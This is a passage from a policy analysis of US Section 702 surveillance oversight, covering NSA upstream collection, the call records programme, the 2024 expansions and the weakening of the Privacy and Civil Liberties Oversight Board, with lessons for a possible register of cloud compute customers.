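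He ordered the government to fix the problem within 30 days or stop that part of the collection. It chose to fix it, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of November 2011 approved the new rules:

- The NSA had to move the riskiest bundles, such as those whose active user was in the United States, into a separate store that only specially trained analysts could open.
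- Before using a message from any bundle, an analyst had to check whether it was wholly domestic and whether it involved a target, and write down the answers. If it was wholly domestic, the NSA had to destroy the entire bundle.
- An analyst could use an American's message that had no connection to a target only to protect against an immediate threat to human life.
- The NSA could normally keep upstream internet data for two years instead of five.

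The new procedures also banned analysts from searching upstream data for known Americans. But under all these rules, the NSA's devices kept collecting the same bundles, so the protection of Americans now depended on whether its staff followed a complicated set of instructions.

### The searches that ended "about" collection

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court said in its opinion of 26 April 2017 that NSA analysts had been searching upstream data for information about Americans despite the ban, much more often than the government had previously disclosed. The NSA's inspector general had examined the first three months of 2015, checking only searches that used identifiers of Americans who were themselves surveillance targets under other parts of FISA. Even this narrow check found violations, and early results from other reviews suggested that the problem was widespread in every period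 examined. The government blacked out the numbers of searches, analysts and Americans involved in the published opinion, as Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out.

The court objected to the late disclosure as well as to the searches. Judge Rosemary Collyer held a hearing on the yearly renewal on 4 October 2016, and the government did not mention the internal reviews. It told her about the searches on 24 October, two days before her deadline for ruling. Collyer attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". She extended the deadline twice while collection continued under the previous year's approval.

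The government's own summary, *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*, describes the searches as inadvertent. Some evidence supports this. The NSA mainly blamed human error, but some of its systems also included upstream data in searches unless the analyst opted out. The same opt-out default caused many of the FBI's improper searches.

The NSA also had trouble establishing which of its systems were involved, and a ban on searching certain data is hard to enforce if the agency doesn't know exactly where that data is. Its early reviews left out search tools that were not connected to its auditing system. In mid-March 2017, almost five months after the disclosure, it was still finishing a list of all the places where it stored upstream data and all the tools that could search it. In April it reported that it had labelled some upstream messages as coming from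 email companies, so analysts had probably searched them under looser rules.

On 30 March 2017 the government proposed to end "about" collection. The NSA would collect only messages to or from a target, and a bundle of messages only if the target was the active user. If it collected anything else, it would destroy the data as soon as it recognised the mistake and report the mistake to the court. It would also delete the upstream internet data it already held, which could take up to a year, though it could keep intelligence reports based on that data. With the problematic bundles gone, Collyer allowed the NSA to search new upstream data for information about Americans under the ordinary rules.

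When the NSA announced on 28 April 2017 that it would stop "about" collection, it acknowledged that it would also lose some other important data (NSA, 2017). The agency could therefore have narrowed its collection earlier if it had accepted that loss. In 2011 it had told the court that it could not exclude certain transactions. This was presumably true of its equipment if the agency wanted to keep everything else it was collecting.

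In January 2018 Congress left the government the option of restarting "about" collection after notifying congressional committees. The 2024 reauthorization act banned the practice outright, nearly thirteen years after the government's letter to Judge Bates. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board confirm that the government has not resumed it.

### Records without content can also exceed an order

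Judge Bates complained in 2011 that, for the third time in less than three years, the government had revealed that it had substantially misrepresented a major programme. The two earlier cases involved metadata, which is information about communications but not their contents.

One NSA programme had collected metadata about internet communications since 2004, under court orders that specified which types of data the agency could take. An internal review completed in August 2009 found that the NSA had exceeded those orders from the start. The government acknowledged that virtually every record the programme generated included some data the court had not authorised. The NSA had repeatedly assured the court that it was collecting only the permitted types.

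The other programme collected Americans' telephone records in bulk. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the government watchdog group POGO, describes how a single order to a company such as AT&T or Verizon could cover the call records of more than 100 million people. The records went into an NSA database that analysts were supposed to search only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. In March 2009 the court found that analysts had broken this rule so often that it had "never functioned effectively". The public learned about the programme in 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

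### Leaving the call records with the companies

Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, which ended bulk collection. Telephone companies would instead keep the data, and the NSA could query it, according to PBS's *NSA deletion of call records raising questions*. The programme covered calls and text messages, and a call record contained the numbers involved and the time or length of the call. The law excluded the content of calls, customers' names and addresses, and location data.

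The new programme began in late November 2015 and worked in two steps:

1. The government asked the surveillance court to approve a specific phone number or similar identifier. It had to show a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the number was linked to a foreign power engaged in international terrorism, or to its agent. The companies then sent the NSA records of every call and text to or from that number.
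2. The NSA sent the companies the numbers that had been in contact with the first one, and the companies returned the records of all of those numbers too.

An order could last up to 180 days, with new records arriving daily. No judge separately reviewed the numbers in the second step. If a suspect had called a brother, a dentist and a pizza restaurant, the companies would also send records of everyone who had called the dentist and the restaurant, unless the NSA excluded those numbers.

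ODNI published totals for the programme's three full years:

| Year | Targets | Call records received |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151,230,968 |
| 2017 | 40 | 534,396,285 |
| 2018 | 11 | 434,238,543 |

These are counts of records, not people, and they include duplicates, so a call reported by two companies counted twice. Still, the 2017 total averages about 13.4 million records per target. If every number in contact with a target made or received 20 calls and texts a day for 180 days, each would produce 3,600 records, and it would take about 3,700 such numbers to reach 13.4 million. A few very busy numbers, such as an automated reminder service, would reach that total more quickly.

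ODNI also reported that the 2018 records contained 19,372,544 different phone numbers and similar identifiers. With 11 targets, that would be about 1.8 million identifiers each. POGO cautions that orders from late 2017, when there were 40 targets, may still have been producing records in 2018. If all 51 targets contributed, the average falls to about 380,000. Either average is far below the more than 100 million people covered by a single order under the old programme, but it is still a lot of people to collect records on because of a few dozen suspects.

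### The deletion of 2018

On 28 June 2018 the NSA announced that it had begun deleting all the call records it had received under the new law since 2015 (NSA, 2018). It had received about 686 million by the end of 2017. Several months before the announcement, its analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in data from telephone companies. The agency had no authority to receive some of the records. It could not separate the good records from the rest, so it decided to use none of them.

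Glenn Gerstell, then the NSA's general counsel, explained the cause to the New York Times. At least one company had answered the first request with a list that mixed correct numbers with the numbers of people the target had never contacted. The wrong numbers looked like any others, and when the NSA sent the list back for the second step, the companies supplied the records of people with no connection to the target.

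A small error in the first step could therefore become a large one in the second. Suppose a company returned 100 numbers for a suspect, three of them wrong, and each number had 3,600 records. The NSA would receive 360,000 records, including 10,800 that it had no right to hold. Those records would not look unusual, since each would accurately describe a real call. To find them, someone would have to check the original list of 100 numbers against the company's files, and do the same for every earlier request.

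The Lawfare analysis of the announcement called the episode a "startling failure" in carrying out the 2015 law. The criticism is fair, although the NSA deserves some credit for reporting the problem and deleting all the records instead of arguing that most were probably fine. The agency said it had fixed the root cause and checked that its intelligence reports relied only on properly received records, but outsiders cannot verify either statement. The public never learned which companies were responsible or how many people's records the NSA had wrongly received.

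Despite the fix, in October 2018 a company again sent the NSA records that the agency was not entitled to, according to documents the American Civil Liberties Union obtained in 2019. The NSA said the company had produced inaccurate data and more data than it had asked for. The agency stopped using the programme in early 2019.

### $100 million for fifteen reports

The oversight board reported in February 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019. In that time the NSA produced 15 intelligence reports from the records, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have.

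One of the two led the FBI to look into a person and decide that no further action was needed. The other, about a phone number that American authorities already knew, led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The board found no sign that officials had deliberately misused the programme.

Intelligence agencies seldom give up a power voluntarily, but the NSA suspended the programme after weighing the intelligence gained against the cost and the problems with the data. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress in August 2019 to make the legal authority permanent. Congress let it expire in March 2020. A defender could argue that counterterrorism programmes are a kind of insurance, and that four years is a short time in which to judge one meant to detect rare attacks. That argument might justify a programme that was reliable but rarely needed, but the NSA did not think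 it was enough to keep this one running.

The call records programme's poor results probably don't transfer directly to compute customer data. People had been moving from ordinary calls and texts to internet messaging, which the call records did not include, and a terrorist could switch in a minute. A laboratory that needs thousands of specialised chips has far fewer alternatives. But the programme's cost suggests that using data companies already hold may not be cheap. The NSA had to build and run systems to handle the records, and each company had to produce them in a form and at a speed that its own business did not require.

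### What the companies' role changed

Leaving the records with the companies solved the worst problem of the old programme. The NSA no longer had a database of nearly everyone's calls, so its analysts could not search for any customer they liked. Each investigation had to begin with a number that a judge had approved. When the data turned out to be bad, the NSA had to delete only the records connected with its targets.

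There was no limit on how much a single approved request could bring in. The judge approved one phone number, and the second step automatically extended the collection to people whom nobody suspected.

Relying on the phone companies also made mistakes harder to detect. In the backbone case, the NSA operated the search and could sample the results to see what had gone wrong, though it took a court to make it do so. With the call records, it couldn't inspect the companies' files, so it couldn't easily tell whether the records it received matched its requests. The companies could have checked, but they had no obvious reason to keep checking once their systems were running. A rule requiring companies to test their data before sending it, and to send a sample to an independent auditor, would have addressed this problem.

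It was also easier for the NSA to delete the call records because they were of so little use. In 2011, when upstream collection was producing valuable intelligence, the government fought to keep the bundles, and the court let it do so under stricter rules. An agency that relied heavily on a register of compute customers would probably fight to keep its data too.

### An automatic feed from a cloud provider

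A compute customer register could fail in the same way if an automatic feed sent the agency more than the law allows. Suppose a provider must report foreign customers who rent more than a certain number of chips, and it selects them by billing address. The feed would include an American company that pays its bills through an office in Dublin. It might also treat a foreign reseller as one large customer and include the records of hundreds of small American firms that buy through it. A routine software update could add details nobody had asked for, such as every employee's sign-in times or the names of stored files. The agency would probably not notice, because each record would be accurate and look like all the others. If the agency then asked for every customer who shared a payment card or internet address with someone in the feed, the original mistake would lead it to collect still more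 people's records.

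## How Congress widened Section 702 in 2024: more providers and more purposes

In the internet backbone and telephone cases, the NSA received data beyond what the law allowed. The 2024 reauthorization act expanded what the law allows by requiring a wider range of companies to help with Section 702 surveillance and adding drug trafficking to the subjects the agencies may pursue. Compliance rates do not capture this growth because agencies break no rules when they use the new powers.

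### The company that challenged its directive

A Section 702 directive binds a company only if it is an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024 that term covered telephone carriers, services that let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services as defined in the Stored Communications Act. It also included a catch-all for "any other communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or in storage.

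In 2022 a company that had received a directive asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to cancel or narrow it. The court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2022) records the dispute, but the government blacked out the company's name and the nature of its service before publishing the opinion in August 2023. The company accepted that it was a provider for some of what it did, but not for the service in dispute.

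Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed that a company can be a provider for one service and not for another. The government argued that the disputed service gave users the ability to send or receive communications. Contreras found that the company did much less than the services other courts had put in that category, such as internet access and social media messaging. He cited rulings about mobile phones, which let people use an email service but do not provide one. He also rejected the government's argument that the company fell into the catch-all category, and he modified the directive. The government appealed, and a higher surveillance court agreed with him in 2023.

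Section 702 clearly covered cloud storage long before 2024, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google could receive directives for customers' stored files. Contreras's list of services that already qualified included "storing messages or files for users to retrieve", and chip rental probably counts as remote computing. Peter Swire, a privacy law scholar, argued in testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird that the older wording could apply to almost any company operating in both the EU and the United States. The 2024 change matters more for firms that own or service equipment but don't run email or file storage for anyone, such as a company that rents floor space and power to a cloud provider.

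### From communications to equipment

Congress responded to the rulings with Section 25 of the 2024 act, which added a category for "any other service provider" with access to "equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" electronic messages. This is broader than the old catch-all, which applied to communication companies with access to communications, because it includes any kind of service company with access to the equipment, even if the equipment is not yet carrying anyone's messages. Congress also added "custodians" to the officers, employees and agents whom the government can enlist.

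The new category excludes "a public accommodation facility", "a dwelling", "a community facility" and "a food service establishment", which broadly means hotels, homes, community centres and restaurants. Offices, warehouses and data centres are not on the list. The drafters needed to exempt restaurants, which suggests that the main clause is broad.

During the Senate debate, one senator accepted the government's assurances but still called the plain language "very broad". The senator gave the example of a company that installs or repairs Wi-Fi, which would have to provide communications to the government and could tell nobody (Congressional Record, 2024). On a literal reading, the definition could also cover an office landlord or a cleaning contractor with keys to the server room. The Brennan Center wrote that it covered almost every business in the United States, which is probably an overstatement,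 because it is hard to describe a shop that only sells shoes as a service provider.

Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who had advised the surveillance courts in the case (presumably on appeal, since Contreras declined to appoint an adviser), complained that the amendment "doesn't narrowly close the gap". He blamed the government's refusal to name the type of provider it wanted to cover. The Justice Department largely agreed about the cause, explaining that the clause avoided a precise description so as not to alert foreign adversaries to sensitive collection techniques. Foreign targets would have learned from a precise definition which service to stop using, so Congress passed a law broader than its secret purpose required.

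### The Justice Department's promise

To reassure senators, Assistant Attorney General Carlos Uriarte wrote to the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee on 17 April 2024, and Attorney General Garland (2024) endorsed the letter the next day. The Justice Department promised to apply the definition "exclusively" to the type of provider in the court case. It called the number of such companies "extremely small", offered to identify them to Congress in a classified appendix, and promised to report every six months on any use of the new wording. Congress already receives a copy of every directive, so members with access to classified material can check how the department applies the definition.

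Uriarte also wrote that it would be unlawful to use the definition to target a business, home or place of worship in the United States. That is correct, but the critics were worried about who would have to help the agencies. An email company can hand over the contents of one foreigner's account. A landlord or repair firm could usually only give the agencies access to equipment that also carries other people's messages. The government would then have to pick out the target's messages itself, as the NSA did on the internet backbone.

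The Hill's *DOJ courts Senate on warrantless spy bill ahead of looming deadline* reported that the letter had not persuaded some lawmakers. Senator Ron Wyden proposed deleting Section 25, but the Senate rejected his amendment by 58 votes to 34 on 19 April, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 1820 to House Bill 7888* (2024).

In April 2026, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the department had told them it was keeping its promise, but they did not describe any check of their own. Critics object that a promise by one government does not bind the next. The department under President Trump says it has honoured the letter Garland and Uriarte wrote under President Biden, which is some evidence that the promise can survive a change of administration. But a later Attorney General could abandon it without a vote in Congress, and the public might not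 find out.

A company that received a directive could still challenge it in the surveillance court. The company that did so in 2022 won because the statute did not cover its service. Under the new wording the same argument would probably fail, regardless of what the department had told senators. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, testified that the act lets the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. She was describing what the act allows, and the department was describing how it uses the act, so both accounts can be accurate.

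### Bills that would narrow the definition

In May 2024 a group of organisations asked the government to reveal the type of provider in the court case. They argued in a letter, posted on the Brennan Center website, that without this information the definition would probably remain too broad. The government had apparently still not revealed it when Congress took up the question again in early 2026.

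Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the *Security And Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3893, on 23 February with one more sponsor from each party. It would renew Section 702 for two years, require warrants to read Americans' messages, and limit which providers can receive directives. In *Lee, Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Protections Against Warrantless Data Searches* (2026), Lee's office says the current wording could draw in almost any business, religious organisation or charity that uses email or voicemail. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the Attorney General would have to submit these directives to the surveillance court within seven days. The government would also have 180 days to review whether it could make the type of provider public.

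A House bill from Representative Andy Biggs, the *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026), has a similar clause. It would let the government use the new category only for the type of service in the 2022 and 2023 court opinions, which would turn the department's promise into law. Before collecting anything, the government would have to describe to the court the equipment, the kind of access and the help it wanted. The court could then review the directive and would have 30 days to do so. A separate clause would end the wider definition on 31 December 2026, and another bill before Congress, S. 4082, would repeal it.

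Tying the limit to the court opinions would bind later governments. But the published versions omit the type of service, so the public could not work out the law's scope unless the declassification review succeeded. This entire part of FISA lapsed in June 2026, so the House bill that renews Section 702 unchanged would also restore the wide definition.

### Drug trafficking becomes foreign intelligence

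FISA defines foreign intelligence partly by a list of threats. Until 2024 the list covered attacks and other hostile acts, sabotage, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and spying. The 2024 act added the international production, trade, and financing of "illicit synthetic drugs, opioids, cocaine, or other drugs driving overdose deaths" and of the chemicals used to make them.

Under the definition, information about a foreigner need only relate to protecting the country against one of the threats, but information about a US person must be necessary for that protection. Suppose the NSA targets a chemical broker abroad who supplies fentanyl laboratories. An American freight agent who arranges the shipments writes to him, and an analyst could reasonably call the information in that message necessary for stopping the trade. An old friend in Phoenix also writes, mentioning that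 his neighbour sells a few pills. The friend's message has some relation to the drug trade and might interest a county prosecutor, but it is not necessary for protecting the country.

In December 2024 the government asked the court to approve Certification D, which covers drug trafficking. On 20 February 2025 the court approved the certification and the FBI's rules for it, but rejected the NSA's and the CIA's minimization and querying procedures because they did not take proper account of the stricter test. The court could not tell what limits, if any, would apply when those agencies passed on information like the Phoenix message.

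The rules for the older certifications do not spell out the stricter test either. The court treated drugs differently because the subject is so broad that a substantial volume of the information was far more likely to fail the test. That seems right, since the drug trade, unlike a foreign weapons programme, has millions of American customers.

The two agencies submitted new rules in March that included the test, guidance on applying it, and a duty to document decisions about whether keeping or sharing an American's information was necessary. The court approved the rules on 9 April. It also ordered quarterly figures on searches for Americans and on sharing, and random samples of the searches with their written justifications and results. The government had already volunteered tighter limits on sharing evidence of crimes, so that the certification would not become "an instrument of ordinary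 crime control". The agencies began using the certification in mid-2025.

### Checking travellers, first for terrorism and then for drugs

The new purpose had already spread to another use of the data, the vetting of foreigners who apply to travel to the United States. The NSA searches raw Section 702 data for information about the applicants at the request of the National Vetting Center, which coordinates such checks across the government. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security decide whom to admit.

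The government first proposed these searches in October 2021, and only to look for links to international terrorism. The court approved them in April 2023 after considering whether they complied with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In most of the searches described so far, an analyst starts with a reason to be interested in a particular person. In vetting, that reason is the person's application to travel, so the names will include students, nurses and grandparents whom nobody suspects of anything.

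In 2024 the court allowed the NSA to look for links to drug trafficking as well when vetting travellers. The government said it wanted to "meet the congressional intent" of the new act. But Congress had added drugs in one clause and dealt with travellers in another, which required at least one agency's rules to "enable the vetting of all" foreigners applying to travel. Board staff point out that the NSA's rules already did so. The government therefore combined the two clauses itself when it extended the vetting to drugs, though this was a fairly natural step.

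The NSA may not vet anyone it knows, or should know, is in the United States. With limited exceptions, it may share what it finds about an American only if the information is significant foreign intelligence and is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking. Foreign applicants have much less protection. A search that returns an innocent message from a cousin's phone could presumably delay a visa without the applicant learning why.

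The NSA told board staff that the extension gave it an "unparalleled" ability to find connections "to a myriad of transnational criminal activity". The wording may be loose, but it covers much more than terrorism and drugs. The staff did not object to it, and concluded instead that current vetting might not go as far as Congress wanted.

### The defence of these changes

Supporters can fairly reply that Congress and the court knew about these changes. Senators debated the provider clause and kept it by a clear majority. The court rejected two agencies' versions of the drug rules and took about eighteen months to approve traveller vetting. The same act also reduced some of the agencies' powers, for example by banning "about" collection outright and restricting the FBI's searches.

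Supporters can also point to results. Board staff report that Section 702 collection identified several people tied to a travel network linked to Islamic State, which allowed more thorough screening of travellers bound for the United States. It also revealed that an al-Qaeda member had access to fraudulent travel documents. CIA Director John Ratcliffe testified in March 2025 that Section 702 information was behind 90% of the agency's successful interdictions of synthetic drugs.

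Ratcliffe's figure suggests that Section 702 is valuable against drug smuggling, but it cannot show how much the purpose added in 2024 has helped. He gave the figure before the court had approved the CIA's rules for the drug certification, so the agency must have obtained that intelligence under the older certifications. The staff consider it too early to judge the new certification's effect on privacy, and it is probably too early to judge its benefits as well.

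Supporters also tend to overlook that the court does not review whether a new purpose strays too far from the original one, which is for Congress to decide. When Congress added drugs to the definition of foreign intelligence, it changed every rule that relies on the definition, including those on targets, searches, sharing and travellers. Members who voted for the change to help fight fentanyl smugglers may not have considered its effect on visa applicants.

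### New uses for a register of cloud customers

Nobody has yet built a compute customer register, so this is inference, but agencies would probably come to use one for purposes its designers did not intend. Congress might create a register to find foreign organisations that train large AI models on rented chips. Trade officials could then ask to search it for companies that evade tariffs, immigration officers could use it to check where a visa applicant had signed in from, and the police could look up who had rented a particular server. Each request would sound reasonable, because the records would already exist and one more search would take little effort. Congress might not even have to amend the register's own law. If that law allowed searches for "foreign intelligence", adding a threat to the definition of that term would open the register to a new purpose, as happened with travellers.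 The register could also help agencies choose whose content to collect under Section 702, since an analyst who noticed a foreign customer's unusually large bill could also see the customer's email address.

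## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board: its findings and its loss of members

Auditors who look for broken rules have no reason to object when Congress loosens the rules. Congress gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) the wider question of whether a surveillance programme balances security and privacy reasonably. The board has published three reports on Section 702. President Trump removed three of its four members in January 2025, and it has had only one member since.

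### What the board can and cannot do

Congress created the board in 2004, after the commission on the 11 September attacks recommended one. At first the board was part of the President's office, and its members served at the President's pleasure. In 2007 Congress dropped that wording and made the board an independent agency. It has five seats. The President nominates members, and the Senate confirms them to six-year terms. Only the chair works full time, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. The board needs a quorum of at least three members to vote on its business.

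The law entitles the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to see any federal agency's relevant records, including classified ones, and to interview officials. To get something from a private company, it has to ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. The agencies still control much of what the public learns. For the 2026 report, the board's staff had to ask the intelligence agencies to declassify material, and a fuller version went only to the White House, the agencies and Congress.

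The board can only advise and publish. It cannot order an agency to do anything, punish anyone or take a case to court, so its influence depends on whether its reports persuade people.

### The 2014 report

The board published its first report on Section 702 in July 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's leaks. The report was the first full public description of how the programme worked.

All five members agreed that Congress had authorised the core of the programme and that it was lawful and valuable. They did not consider it bulk collection, because analysts chose each target individually. They also thought it would be a poor tool for political spying, since the agencies could not use it to follow everything one American did. But they believed three features brought it close to the limit of what the Fourth Amendment allowed: "about" collection, searches for particular Americans, and the unknown,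 possibly large number of Americans' messages that the agencies collected incidentally.

The board made ten recommendations, including that NSA analysts write down why they expected a target to provide foreign intelligence, and that NSA and CIA analysts record the facts that justified each search for an American. It wanted the surveillance court to receive random samples of targeting decisions and searches. It also asked the NSA to look for ways to limit "about" collection and to estimate how many Americans' messages it was collecting.

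The board asked less of the FBI, recommending that the bureau's rules describe its searches more accurately and that the government limit the use of Section 702 data in ordinary criminal cases. Two members, David Medine and Patricia Wald, wanted a judge to approve searches for information about Americans, but the other three did not join them.

In hindsight the board was too lenient with the FBI. It asked for written facts from two other agencies but not from the FBI, whose searches later caused the most trouble. In 2018 the surveillance court faulted the bureau for not requiring written facts.

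### The split of 2023

When the board published its second report in September 2023, it had five new members. Sharon Bradford Franklin (the chair), Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc were Democratic appointees, and Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno were Republican ones. As Tucker reported at the time, the board recommended that Congress renew the programme. All five members agreed on this, but they split three to two over what should change.

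The majority's main proposal was that the surveillance court approve each search term for a US person before staff could read the messages it returned, except in emergencies or when the person consented. For foreign intelligence searches, the judge would have applied the existing test of whether the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. This was milder than the warrant many reformers wanted, because the government would not have needed probable cause. The majority argued that the FBI's record showed the need for an independent decision-maker. It also said the government had provided little evidence that the FBI's nearly five million searches for Americans from 2019 to 2022 had been valuable.

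In a separate statement, Williams and DiZinno argued that applying to a court would take so long that it would in effect end most of these searches. They also feared that it would restore the barrier between foreign intelligence and domestic investigations that many officials blamed for the failure to stop the 2001 attacks. They thought the FBI's recent reforms were working and that Congress should strengthen the bureau's internal controls instead.

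The FBI's compliance in its recorded searches later improved greatly without a requirement for a judge's approval, which supports the minority on one point. The improvement does not address the majority's argument about independence, because the people approving the searches still work for the FBI. Neither plan would have caught the searches run through the FBI's filter, which were not recorded. Staff who did not think they were running a search would not have asked a judge for approval, and internal auditors would have had no log to check.

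### The removals of January 2025

DiZinno left in December 2023, so the board had four members when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. The next day, a White House personnel official emailed the Democratic members and told them to resign within two days or lose their jobs. They did not resign, and the White House dismissed them, leaving only Williams. A spokesman told The Record that the agency still had "significant ability to continue functioning" with her and its staff.

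LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. They claimed that the only purpose of the dismissals was to deprive the board of a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The defendants included the President, Williams and the board.

The statute does not say whether the President may dismiss a member. On 21 May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that it implicitly protected members from dismissal because Congress had designed the board to be independent, and he ordered the government to reinstate both men. According to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*, he wrote that a board whose members the President could dismiss at will would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". MLex's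 *PCLOB structure, function don't show Congress' intent to prevent removal* (2025) reports that the Justice Department argued on appeal that only "clear and explicit language" could restrict the President's power to dismiss members.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended Walton's order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The three judges thought the government would probably win because the statute did not clearly limit the President's power. They also held that forcing a President to work with officials he had dismissed would interfere with his control of the executive branch. The full court refused to reconsider, and in October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission.

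### After the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. It overruled a 1935 decision that had protected members of such commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the FTC's executive power to issue binding regulations, decide cases against companies and sue in federal court. The same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

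The oversight board does none of the things that made the FTC's power executive. Congress might still be able to protect members of a purely advisory body from removal, though the ruling did not define the limits of executive power and a later court could disagree. This would not help LeBlanc and Felten much, because they would also have to show that the existing statute protects them, which the appeals court had already doubted. It is unclear whether that court has formally ended their case since June, but neither man has returned to the board.

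Even a victory would probably not restore a quorum. Walton's order recognised that Felten could serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest, and LeBlanc until January 2028. In mid-November 2026, Williams was still the only member named on the board's news page, *Events and Press*, so LeBlanc's return would bring the board to two members.

Dismissals were also not the only reason the board lacked a quorum. The dates in PCLOB's *Board Members* reveal three earlier gaps, all of which arose because the President and the Senate left seats empty:

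| Period without a quorum | Members in office |
|---|---|
| January 2008 to August 2012 | None |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | Two, then one |
| July 2021 to February 2022 | Two |
| Since January 2025 | One |

The gaps cover about 100 of the 221 months since Congress enacted Section 702 in July 2008. In September 2018 PCLOB had ten full-time employees, no chair and one part-time member, according to its *Agency Financial Reports*. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that the board could not open new projects during that gap.

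The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still restrain commissions such as the FTC by requiring a quorum before they act. But a quorum rule for a body that only reviews other agencies weakens the restraint on those agencies, because if too few members remain, the review stops while the surveillance continues.

### The staff report of April 2026

In October 2024 the board adopted a policy that lets its staff publish reports without a quorum under certain conditions. That December, the full board approved an update of its 2023 report. The staff completed the update after the removals and published it on 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire. The board did not vote on it, and Williams is the only member named on it.

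The staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 reforms had so far improved both privacy and compliance. Previous boards had worried mainly about too much searching, but the staff were concerned that the FBI might now be running too few searches for information about Americans and that the government might be making too little use of the data to vet travellers.

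The staff acknowledged that their report covered only changes since 2023 and that the 2024 reforms were too recent to assess fully. They also noted that they relied on agencies for most of their figures and that the FBI often could not supply data for earlier years.

Some of the figures deserved more scrutiny than the staff gave them. FBI searches run in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025. Searches solely for evidence of a crime rose from 114 to a reported 1,081, though the 2025 figure includes repeats and the actual number may be lower. The law still allows such searches when the government must disclose material in a criminal case, and the FBI said it had more of these disclosure duties in 2025. It also said it had not formally studied the increase in batch searches. The staff concluded that the bureau appeared to be searching efficiently. That may be right, since auditors found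 few violations among the batches, but batch searches had caused much of the earlier trouble.

Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) rejected the whole report. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called it the product of "a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns", and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". The board's spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules adopted by a full board.

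The critics go too far in dismissing the report's facts. Its main finding on FBI compliance agrees with those of the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general, and a full board had also judged the programme valuable in 2014. Later in 2026 the board's staff said the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour, so the agency can still be critical with only one member.

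The critics are right that the report lacks an opposing view. In 2023 Williams, who was in the minority, could publish her objections beside the majority's arguments, so members of Congress could compare the two. In 2026 the board had no Democratic member to write a dissent while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law.

### What the board achieved

The board's clearest success concerned a programme other than Section 702. In January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records was unlawful and should end. Congress ended it the following year with a law that also created a panel of outside experts to advise the surveillance court, as the board had recommended.

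The board's record on Section 702 is more mixed. The NSA and the CIA began requiring written reasons for searches without waiting for Congress. Congress banned "about" collection in 2024, ten years after the board called it one of the programme's most troubling features. The NSA had already stopped it in 2017 because of its own violations. The board's 2023 majority did not persuade Congress to require court approval for searches, although the House nearly passed a stricter version of that requirement.

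The board's staff list nine 2024 changes to the rules for FBI searches. Five of them wrote into law policies that the FBI had already adopted, mostly under pressure from the surveillance court and the Justice Department rather than from the board.

The Justice Department's reviewers, not the board, also discovered the most serious FBI problems. They noticed the rise in improper searches from about 2016 and reported it to the court, and in 2024 they were the first to question the FBI's search filter. The NSA's inspector general exposed the improper searches of upstream data, and NSA analysts noticed the faulty telephone records. These offices were better placed to find such problems because they work with the systems every week, while the board has a small staff and part-time members.

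The board was more useful for explaining problems and judging whether safeguards were adequate. Its 2023 report revealed, for example, that the Justice Department audited some smaller FBI field offices only once every four years. The department's auditors could tell the court which searches were improper, but they had less reason to publicise how many offices they had not visited. The board also considered how valuable the surveillance was, as it had in its 2020 report on the later call records programme.

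### Overlapping overseers and the FBI's audit office

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General argued in 2025 that no single overseer is enough. It credited oversight with exposing the FBI's problems and said several bodies should keep watching the bureau, including the Justice Department's lawyers, the surveillance court, Congress and the FBI's own auditors. The history of Section 702 supports this argument, because a different office exposed the problem in nearly every case.

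However, several overseers can miss the same searches if they rely on the same records. FBI auditors and Justice Department lawyers both review every search labelled as a US-person search, but both rely on the FBI's logs, which left out the filter's searches. The inspector general warned that the two reviews might duplicate each other unnecessarily and suggested that the FBI's auditors could cover more by doing different work.

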